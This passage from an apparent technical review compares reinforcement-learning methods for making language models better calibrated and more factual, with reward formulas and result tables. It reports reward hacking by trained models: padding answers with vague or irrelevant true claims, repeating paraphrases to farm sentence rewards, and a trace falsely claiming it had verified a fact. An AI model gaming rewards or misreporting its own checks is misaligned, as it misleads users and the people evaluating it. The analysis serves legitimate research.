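In mathematics, RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost in two of the three models. It reached 56.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% with the distilled Llama, which was still almost three points below answer-only training. It reached 66.1% with Qwen3-8B, about the same as RLCR. On other subjects, it lowered calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.19 in Llama.

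Some of that improvement may come from the reward's bias towards understated confidence. Unlike RLCR, this reward does not favour an honest $c_a$. With both weights set to 0.5 for illustration, a model with an even chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating about 0.44. These models start out overconfident, so the bias improves their calibration, but it would make a well-calibrated model worse. The extra terms also allow a right answer to score lower than a wrong one. With the same weights, a right answer with $c_a = 0.1$ and $c_r = 0.9$ scores −0.13, less than a wrong answer with both figures at 0.1.

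The older model, Qwen2.5-7B, still separated right from wrong answers poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Its AUROC was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC, barely above chance, despite the lower calibration error. Qwen3-8B did better, with its AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.69.

The tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME, but the headline accuracies average them with easier problems. The main results do not include trace length. Lee and Lee used a judging model to look for shallow reasoning and report that RL-ARC reduced it the most, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. It is therefore unclear how much of the reduction reflects better reasoning and how much reflects traces that merely fit their answers better.

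### Reading confidence without sampling it

Fan and colleagues attribute the bunching of confidence values to having models write their confidence as text. If the correct confidence is 0.7, a model that writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise is right on average, but the variation adds an average of 0.04 to its squared-error penalty. The model can avoid this by writing 0.7 every time. In their measurements, models trained with RLCR and DCPO effectively used fewer than ten different values, and often gave the same value to right and wrong answers.

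Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low, and calculates confidence from the probabilities that the model gives them at a fixed point after the answer:

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}$$

If H has a probability of 0.06 and L has 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. The calculation involves no sampling, so it can produce any value between 0 and 1. It is also differentiable, so training can directly compute how a small change in the model's weights would change $c$, and adjust the weights to bring $c$ closer to its target. RLCR instead has to sample different numbers and reinforce the ones that receive a higher reward.

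The target mixes the answer's correctness with the group's accuracy, as in DCPO. This makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidence in an individual answer towards the average for its question. With equal weights and two right answers in a group of eight, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.

Within a group, CREDO also gives a solution's update more weight when the outcome is far from the model's confidence, as with a confident mistake or an unexpected success. On hard problems, where successes are rare and the model's confidence is low, this strengthens the update from the occasional correct solution, whereas RLCR's incentive is weaker there.

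Fan and colleagues report that their method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared, in both mathematics and programming. The mathematics tests include hard reasoning problems from the AIME of 2024 to 2026, but the main comparison does not cover trace length. The method also gives only one confidence score for a whole answer, so a score of 0.75 on an answer about Magna Carta would not show whether the doubtful part was the year, the place or the language of the charter.

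## Training experiments that score the claims in long answers

Three teams have trained models on rewards that depend on the individual claims in a long answer. All three greatly reduced the share of unsupported claims, but their models differ in the length of their answers. Two teams also documented how models exploited the reward.

### Precision with a bonus for relevance

The main reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision plus a bonus for relevance, is one setting of a longer formula. VeriScore reads the answer without the thinking trace and finds $F$ supported claims out of $T$. The full reward is

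$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu \times [\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}]$$

An output without the required thinking and answer sections gets a reward of −1, whatever it contains. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Before weighting, the second supported claim adds 0.41 and the thirty-first adds 0.03. For the third term, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the output is better. It is instructed not to check facts or let length sway it.

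Suppose one answer about Magna Carta makes five claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 30 are supported. The judge prefers only the longer answer to the reference.

| Weights | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.833 | 0.732 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 0.851 | 0.766 |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.851 | 0.866 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.175 |

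Adding a claim raises the precision term on average if the claim's chance $p$ of being supported is greater than the term's current value, $F/(T+1)$, because the addition changes the term to $(F+p)/(T+2)$ on average. In the long answer, this threshold is 73%. The detail term lowers it to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1.

An answer with no claims gets 0 from the first two terms, the same as an answer in which every claim fails. Even a wild guess scores higher on average, so this reward gives a model almost no reason to say "I don't know". It can still teach a model to leave a doubtful detail out of an otherwise good answer.

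### What each term did

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write a thinking trace by default. Another model wrote 7,000 factual questions for training. Llama produced ten outputs for each of 3,000 questions, following two handwritten examples. Each example had a thinking trace that gave details from memory and expressed doubt about some of them, and an answer that left out the doubtful ones. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama on its most precise output for each question. They used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

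The table gives averages over the six question sets used earlier to compare DeepSeek-R1 with V3. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original Llama's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
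| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (headline model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper presents a reward with three parts, but its main model was trained on only precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. That model still makes more supported claims than the original Llama and half as many unsupported ones. The published averages give a 23% gain in supported claims, but the six scores for the original Llama average 24.1, not the published 23.5, which would make the gain 20%.

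Fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs, before any reinforcement learning, produced almost half of the improvement in precision. It also cut the number of supported claims by a quarter, but GRPO then raised that number above its original level.

The DPO row probably understates how well offline training works. The preference pairs for DPO were chosen for precision alone, so it should be compared with the GRPO run that also rewarded only precision. That online run beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, about four supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate. The headline model added a relevance bonus, and its win rate was another 10.9 points higher.

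Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that training with a precision reward leads models to write short answers. To limit that risk in DPO, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, since the more factual answer is usually the shorter one. But in the GRPO run with a precision reward alone, the number of supported claims rose. The win rate fell to 43.5% because some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

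The detail term's effect is harder to interpret. With λ = 0.01 and no relevance bonus, supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 and precision rose by almost five points. Yet at that weight, going from 30 supported claims to 38 adds only 0.002 to the reward, while replacing one unsupported claim with a supported one in a 20-claim answer adds 0.048. Such a small incentive seems unlikely to have caused such a large change. The table has one result per setting and no spread between repeated runs, so part of the difference could be chance. The result in the last row is more believable, because the weight is ten times as large and both supported and unsupported claims increased, as expected from the lower bar for new claims.

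### Two ways to pad an answer

Any reward based on a share of claims has the same weakness, because supported claims dilute unsupported ones. An answer with ten specific claims, half of them supported, has a precision term of 5/11, or 0.45. Adding 20 statements so general that any search would support them raises the term to 25/31, or 0.81, although the five unsupported claims remain.

Models exploit factuality rewards in two ways. They add facts that don't address the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes that turned into a survey of immigration law, or they stay on the subject but make vague but true statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the second when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward and its answers drifted towards superficial, high-level statements. They describe models exploiting the reward by making fewer claims or more generic ones.

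The relevance bonus is 0.1, so it can't always deter padding. In the example above, padding gains 0.35, so it would raise the total reward even if the answer lost the judge's vote and the bonus with it. In an answer where 20 of 25 claims are already supported, adding ten true claims raises the precision term by only 0.06, which is less than the bonus. The bonus therefore deters padding best on subjects the model already knows well.

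The results by question set fit this, though they don't prove it. On Factory-Hard, the set with the lowest initial precision, the headline model had its lowest win rate (47.1%), and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Judging by the published precision, the total number of claims hardly changed, so the model replaced unsupported claims with supported ones. The model, which has eight billion parameters and no search engine, did not learn those facts from the reward. It may have recalled more by thinking first, or it may have replaced risky specific claims with safer general ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues do not separate these two explanations, although Factory-Hard accounts for about two fifths of the total gain in supported claims.

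Their one pair of full sample answers shows some of both. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original Llama gave the wrong founder, a precise but wrong founding date and a wrong figure for yearly emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dropped the founder and the figure for visits, and added the street address and the hospital's part in the history of insulin coma therapy. It also gave the address twice and said that, like many healthcare facilities, Bellevue played an important role in the COVID-19 pandemic.

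### Paying only for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues avoid dilution by refusing partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, works as follows:

1. Before training, a search engine collects up to ten web pages for each question, and the pages are stored. The questions come from real chats.
2. During training, the policy writes eight outputs per question. For each one, a keyword search picks out eight passages from the stored pages.
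3. Qwen3-32B compares the whole response with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a clear contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

The checker's instructions state that omitting information is not an error, and they allow paraphrases and reasonable inferences.

Padding doesn't help an answer with an error, because adding true sentences leaves the reward at 0. But each added claim is another chance to fail. If an answer makes 30 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the checker catches every false one, the answer passes $0.95^{30}$ of the time, or about 21%. With ten such claims, it passes about 60% of the time.

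Taken alone, that teaches a model to write less. When the model is surer of some claims than of others, it should learn to drop the doubtful ones first, because that raises its expected reward far more. Suppose 20 of the 30 claims are each 99% likely to be true and the other ten are each 87% likely, which again averages 95%. The answer passes 20% of the time. Dropping ten of the safe claims raises that to 22%, while dropping the ten doubtful ones raises it to 82%.

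Nothing in this reward favours keeping the safe claims, however. That is the job of the KL anchor. For a reward $r$ and an anchor of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the anchored objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Binary RAR gives every passing answer the same $r$, so ideal training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the trained model still is. Chen, Asai and colleagues give a theoretical result of this kind, that training makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free answers. They offer this as their explanation of why the model keeps its other skills.

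A precision reward lacks this property. Under $F/(T+1)$, an error-free answer of 30 claims scores 0.97 and an error-free answer of five scores 0.83. With $\beta$ at 0.01, ideal training would favour the longer answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Even in the ideal case, binary RAR still shortens answers on average, because the guarantee concerns the proportions among answers that pass, and short answers pass more often. Suppose the starting model writes ten-claim answers 10% of the time and 30-claim answers otherwise, and every claim is 95% likely to be true. Of 100 answers, about six short ones and 19 long ones pass. After training, short answers would make up 24% of answers, up from 10%.

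### What Binary RAR changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, and compared Binary RAR with several other methods. The first four rows below give the percentage of unsupported claims or wrong answers, so lower is better, while higher is better in the remaining rows.

| Test | Before training | DPO | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 76.2 | 66.9 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
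| WildHallucinations (often rare subjects) | 47.6 | 39.8 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2 | 65.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science, multiple choice) | 50.0 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval (judged chat quality) | 54.7 | 53.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| ArenaHard (judged chat quality) | 18.7 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.8 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
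| Minerva (quantitative science) | 80.7 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.5 | 86.7 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 67.4 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

The average rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% on the two long-answer tests and from 60.6% to 27.6% on the two short-answer tests. Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were similar, falling from 66.2% to 37.7% on the long-answer tests and from 68.7% to 41.9% on the short-answer tests.

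On biographies, the model improved by making fewer incorrect claims. These fell from about 21 per biography to five, while correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6, and the total fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Cutting text at random would have removed about five correct claims as well, which suggests that the model had usable information about which of its claims were doubtful. The model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead went from 10.3 supported claims per biography to 14.8, a result that a reader who wants a fuller biography would prefer.

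Chat answers also became shorter after Binary RAR training, and their judged quality barely changed. The AlpacaEval score in the table adjusts for length. Without that adjustment, the win rate was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after.

### Saying "I don't know" to short questions

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a right answer, because it contradicts nothing. The three-valued reward gives it less. A model that only maximised the binary reward should abstain unless it is certain, and only the constraint that holds it close to its earlier behaviour keeps it answering.

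The anchor worked well enough here. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It got 40.2% of the PopQA questions it answered right, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, the same measure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
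| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave up two or three right answers to avoid 44 wrong ones. On GPQA, it gave up almost five right answers to avoid 22 wrong ones. About 17% of the GPQA answers it gave up would have been right, less than the 25% expected from guessing blindly among four options, so those answers were worth little.

The model kept its knowledge through training. When the prompt required an answer, it got 20.6% of PopQA and 48.8% of GPQA questions right, compared with 20.2% and 48.2% before training. The large effect of the training therefore appears only in tests that let the model abstain.

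### When the anchor is too weak

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its win rate on AlpacaEval. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this.

The formula for the ideal policy does not predict such a difference. At either strength, $e^{1/\beta}$ is so large that failing answers would disappear and passing ones would keep their proportions. Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps based on eight samples per question. If those steps move the policy towards short answers, the reward does not correct the drift, because short answers pass. The anchor has to correct it, and a threefold difference in its strength decided whether training succeeded. Anyone using this reward on another model would need to find the right strength again, and should track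 the number of correct claims during the search.

### Which part of the design matters

Binary RAR differs from a VeriScore reward in three respects. It penalises contradictions instead of missing support, it judges the response as a whole, and it gives no partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three rewards that lie between the two:

- **VeriScore with a threshold** gives 1 if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It remained sensitive to style, and answer quality fell.
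- **The share of claims that nothing contradicts** led the model to write true statements that were less relevant.
- **A rating from 0 to 10** by the same checker let the model exploit the checker's taste for certain styles.

They conclude that success depends on combining a whole-response judgment with a binary reward. Dilution explains at least the first two failures. Under a threshold of 50% precision, an answer with eight supported claims out of 20 fails, but adding five platitudes makes it 13 out of 25, and it passes. Scoring only contradictions doesn't prevent this if the score is still a share of the claims. The experiment doesn't test a claim-by-claim check that fails an answer if any claim is contradicted, so it can't show whether judging the response as a whole matters, or only the rule that one error is enough to fail.

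The comparison with VeriScore is also limited evidence about the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The VeriScore baseline is a continuous factuality score, and its description mentions no relevance bonus, so it corresponds to their precision-only run rather than their headline model. Both teams saw a drop in that setting, with Llama's win rate falling from 50% to 43.5% and Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2. The relevance bonus more than reversed the drop in Llama, so it might have reversed much of the drop in Qwen too. However, Amatya and colleagues found that the relevance term contributed little when they retrained a model with the full reward.

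The Binary RAR runs also typically lasted 2,000 steps, while the VeriScore run stopped at 1,000 because quality was getting worse. Stopping early probably limited both the loss of quality and the factual improvement. On WildHallucinations, the VeriScore run was only 0.3 points behind Binary RAR, so in Qwen3-8B almost all of Binary RAR's advantage on long answers comes from the biographies.

Despite these differences, the experiments support two conclusions: rewarding precision alone makes answers worse, and either a relevance bonus or an all-or-nothing rule can prevent most of that damage. It is still unclear which of the two is better. Binary RAR looks safer for short questions, where the model must be able to decline to answer. The relevance bonus looks better where readers want detail, provided that someone checks what the added detail contains.

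### A checklist of what the model knows

Both rewards depend on web evidence, and neither specifies which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems with their KLCF method. They assume that a model can't be trained to state facts it never learnt but can be trained to state more of those it has, so they first identify which facts it has learnt.

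For each training question, the untrained model writes eight answers. A small model extracts the claims, and a checker compares each one with passages from a copy of Wikipedia. After duplicates and trivia are removed, the supported claims become the question's checklist, which has about 11 items for a 14-billion-parameter model. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small scorer that estimates, without looking anything up, how likely a claim is to be true. Claims that the passages neither support nor refute are left out of both the checklist and the scorer's training data.

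During reinforcement learning, a third small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main part of the reward is

$$\kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}+N_{\text{miss}}} + \gamma\,\frac{N_{\text{con}}}{N_{\text{con}}+N_{\text{contra}}} + \mu\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average truth score of all claims in the answer and the weights add up to 1. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

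Suppose the checklist for Magna Carta has ten items. A full answer gets seven right, contradicts one and misses two, and its claims have an average truth score of 0.80. A one-sentence answer gets one item right and has a truth score of 0.98.

| Weights (κ, γ, μ) | Full answer | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.817 | 0.700 |
| Both (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0.794 | 0.765 |
| Truth score only (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | 0.980 |

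The truth score alone favours saying as little as possible, and the checklist counteracts this. An off-topic fact earns nothing from the checklist but can still raise the average truth score, so the combined reward only partly discourages padding.

The experiments follow the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B directly from its pretrained version, using different reward weights. In the table, recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims, and win rate against the untrained model.

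| Weights (κ, γ, μ) | Biographies, precision | LongWiki, recall | LongWiki, precision | Factory-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.43 | 0.68 | 22.9% |
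| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 15.3% |

Recall and the win rate both collapse when the weight on recall reaches zero. The second-to-last row keeps the checklist's precision term, so that term is evidently not enough to make the model cover the subject. The high win rates are less impressive than they appear because the opponent is a pretrained model with no chat training, prompted with ten examples.

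A more demanding comparison starts from Qwen-14B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Using FActScore alone as the reward raised precision on LongWiki from 0.53 to 0.65 but lowered recall from 0.50 to 0.47. Adding a simple reward for the number of claims brought recall to 0.62 and precision to 0.57, while KLCF reached 0.66 and 0.60. On Factory-Hard, the simple combination had a slightly higher F1 than KLCF (0.247 against 0.242). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding the number of claims, with the checklist adding a smaller improvement.

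The clearer advantage is that scoring takes less time and fewer tokens. With calls sent in parallel, scoring an answer took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore, and the checkers processed about 1,450 tokens instead of 334,000. Preparing the checklists and scorers took 20 hours, but later runs can reuse them.

The drawback is that nothing checks the policy's claims against external evidence during training. The truth scorer learnt from claims made by the untrained model, and Li and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero for their main runs, so the policy could move towards text that the scorer had never seen. The improvement in external tests suggests that this did not cause serious problems. However, those tests are only partly independent, because the biographies were checked against the same copy of Wikipedia that supplied the checklists.

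### What happened to the thinking

None of the three papers shows that a factuality reward preserves deep reasoning, and each leaves out a different part of the evidence.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that reasoning traces and answers both grew quickly at the start of training and then levelled off, so the reward did not teach the model to skip thinking. They used a larger Llama model to classify the methods in 3,920 traces. Common methods included summarising, explaining, defining, comparing and combining facts from several places. In an earlier collection of traces, mostly on mathematics and programming, the most common methods were checking one's own work, exploring, calculating and backtracking. The larger Llama model also rated the helpfulness of nearly every trace at 9 out of 10. The researchers left those ratings out of their main results because a judge that gives everything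 the same mark may not be able to distinguish more helpful traces from less helpful ones.

They report no mathematics scores. Their starting model did not reason at length before training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to do so with a factuality reward. They did not test how the reward affects a model that already solves hard problems.

Chen, Asai and colleagues started from such a model and tested mathematics, but they give no trace lengths in their results or appendix. The scores held up, although these tests would miss many kinds of damage. Qwen3-8B already solves 93% of GSM8K, and the gain of 1.6 points on Minerva is about four of its 272 problems. Mathematics and programming scores also changed little under most of the other training methods, including the VeriScore reward that hurt chat quality. The team attributes this to the training questions having little in common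 with those subjects. A policy could have learnt to think less about factual questions while reasoning as before about arithmetic, and none of these scores would show it.

The four benchmarks that Li and colleagues use all ask for long factual answers. Their method also raised precision on biographies from 61.1% to 65.0% in a chat model that writes no reasoning trace. Such gains therefore do not require reasoning, so a higher factuality score is not evidence of better reasoning.

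KLCF and the VeriScore-based reward score only the final answer, so a model can write anything in its trace without a direct penalty. In the sample trace about Bellevue Hospital, the trained model recalls the address and adds that it should be correct, "as I've verified it before", although it had no search engine and had verified nothing.

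## Training experiments that score the reasoning text

A reward can also score the thinking trace, so that an invented fact there lowers the reward even when the final answer is right. Three teams have trained language models this way, and all report fewer false or unsupported claims with little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics. The difficulty is that models also use the trace to try out ideas, which have no support until they are tested.

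### A sign for every sentence

Li and Ng designed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) for questions that come with passages from Wikipedia. The entailment model HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the trace with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The output's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual, and FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage wherever the sentence and the outcome disagree. With $s$ for a sentence's score and $A$ for the output's advantage, the rule amounts to

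$$\hat{A} = s\,|A| \ \text{ if } s = \pm 1, \qquad \hat{A} = A \ \text{ if } s = 0$$

Suppose the passages state that John came to the throne in 1199 and granted Magna Carta in 1215. Of eight outputs, four reason like the right attempt below and four like the wrong one. The sentence scores average zero in both attempts, so each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, while each wrong one gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.

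| Attempt | Sentence | Score | Plain GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | John came to the throne in 1205. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Right | Wait. | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | He granted the charter in 1215. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong | John came to the throne in 1199. | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wait. | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | He granted the charter in 1225. | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Plain GRPO reinforces "1205" and suppresses "1199", while FSPO does the opposite. When a sentence scores 1 or −1, the outcome affects the size of the update but not its direction. "Wait" keeps the output's advantage, so training still reinforces it in attempts that succeed and suppresses it in attempts that fail. A true sentence also gets a positive update even if it contributes nothing to the solution.

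FSPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, the two-choice test. These gains are weak evidence that the sentence scores help. The training mix held about 8,000 mathematics problems and only 2,000 factual questions, and any reinforcement learning on that many mathematics problems would probably improve a base model's mathematics. Learning the required answer format might also explain some of the gain on HaluEval-QA, where the model started just below the 50% expected by chance.

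The fair comparison is between FSPO and plain GRPO trained on the same mix. Li and Ng present it only as training curves, in which FSPO stays above GRPO on both tests. FSPO also stays above a version that adds the sentence scores to the reward but never reverses a sign, so the reversal seems to help. Li and Ng don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance.

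FSPO's lead on MATH-500 is surprising, because Li and Ng scored sentences only on the factual questions and used ordinary GRPO for the mathematics problems. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a fact-checker penalises steps in a mathematical solution. It does suggest limiting the share of factual questions in the training mix, because MATH-500 accuracy fell and the gain on HaluEval-QA shrank when Li and Ng used 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000.

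FSPO and GRPO produced responses of similar length, so FSPO did not become more factual by shortening the trace. But responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and models that reason at length often produce several thousand. The FSPO model solved five of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME (16.7%), while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's long traces scored 55.5%. Similar lengths under this limit are poor evidence that FSPO training would preserve long reasoning.

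### Safe sentences that add nothing

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined whether false reasoning steps do harm when the answer is right. They gave small reasoning models news articles and asked questions about the articles, then used a judging model to check the answers and reasoning traces against the text. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the articles supported 67% of the answers, but only 6% of the traces contained no unsupported sentences.

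The team then took cases with a right answer and an unsupported step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions to trigger the same mistake. The distilled model failed on 59% of them and Qwen3-1.7B on 49%. Those rates are inflated because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions per case and the team kept the one that caused the most errors. The team also didn't compare these questions with ones built around true steps. Still, the result makes it less plausible that false steps behind right answers are harmless.

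FaithRL also uses HHEM-2.1 but treats failed attempts differently from FSPO. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each sentence of the trace gets 1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all tokens in the group. Whenever the checker flags a sentence, FaithRL also cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue from there. The two versions share a beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from the text after the cut.

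Training on the sentence scores alone led to a new kind of reward hacking. In one training example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model identified both directors early in its trace, then repeated this in sentence after sentence, adding each time that it "aligns with" the passage. It mentioned dates for both men but never compared the dates. The checker accepts a paraphrase of the passage as readily as a useful inference, so each repetition earned another point.

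Nie and colleagues countered this with an *information-gain penalty*. An embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, finds the earlier sentence most similar to the current one. If the similarity is above 0.9, the current sentence counts as a repeat. A supported sentence then earns

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2\,L)$$

where $L$ is the number of times the trace has returned to that earlier sentence. Successive repeats therefore earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A separate term penalises repeated strings of words.

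The penalty discourages a repeat only if it brings the repeat's token reward below the group's average. If that average is 0.5, the third repeat is the first with a negative advantage. On a hard question where most attempts fail, the average might be −0.4, and then even the fifth repeat in a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.4. The penalty also doesn't apply to a sentence that is new and true but irrelevant.

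Nie and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 factual questions with accompanying passages. The training data contained no mathematics. The cells below give the percentage of answers that the passage supports, then accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. Both are averages over five question sets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
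| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL scores highest in every comparison. FSPO has no consistent advantage over GRPO, a less favourable result than Li and Ng's own curves show. However, Nie and colleagues describe FSPO as averaging the sentence scores and do not mention the sign reversal, so their version may lack this step, which is the most important part of FSPO. The GRPO baseline also has problems. Rewarding only right answers lowered the distilled model's accuracy by six points, which suggests that something went wrong in that run.

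Most of FaithRL's gain in supported answers on the distilled model came from resampling paired continuations. Without this step, the share of supported answers fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's 66.2%, although scoring each sentence still raised accuracy. Removing the information-gain penalty lowered the share by only 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2.

The traces themselves did improve when checked by Qwen3-32B, which took no part in the training reward. It labelled 21% of the sentences behind the distilled model's right answers unsupported before training and 7.5% after. Outputs during training were also far shorter than under GRPO, averaging 337 tokens against 1,027 for the distilled model and 231 against 1,805 for Qwen3-1.7B. The study doesn't report lengths from before training, so part of the gap may come from GRPO making traces longer.

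A short trace is probably enough for finding a fact in a passage. It matters more whether the habit of writing short traces carries over to problems that need longer ones. After FaithRL training, the distilled model's score rose from 71.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 75.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K. With GRPO, it reached 71.8% and 79.2%. These results are encouraging, but they include no AIME-level problems and no trace lengths for mathematics.

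### Checking the trace of a model that answers from memory

In FSPO and FaithRL, the evidence comes with the question. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained models that answer from memory, and used a knowledge base only to calculate the reward. GPT-4o-mini splits the trace into atomic facts and checks each against the most relevant entries. The reward has three parts:

- **Format:** +1 if the output has the required thinking and answer sections, −1 otherwise.
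- **Outcome:** +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.
- **Facts:** the share of facts in the trace that the knowledge base supports, or 0 if the trace contains none.

The outcome affects the total reward more than the quality of the trace does. A right answer after a trace with no supported facts earns 3, the same as a refusal after a flawless trace. When the traces are equally good, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Under TruthRL's three-valued reward, the threshold is one half.

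Ren and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, and compared KnowRL with TruthRL. The table gives percentages averaged over five answers per question. The SimpleQA columns use a sample of 300 questions.

| Model and training | SimpleQA, wrong | SimpleQA, declined | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, untrained | 59.5 | 35.7 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
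| Skywork, TruthRL | 49.1 | 46.6 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| Skywork, KnowRL | 40.2 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 38.0 |
| R1-Distill, untrained | 62.5 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| R1-Distill, TruthRL | 50.7 | 46.1 | 44.3 | 31.3 |
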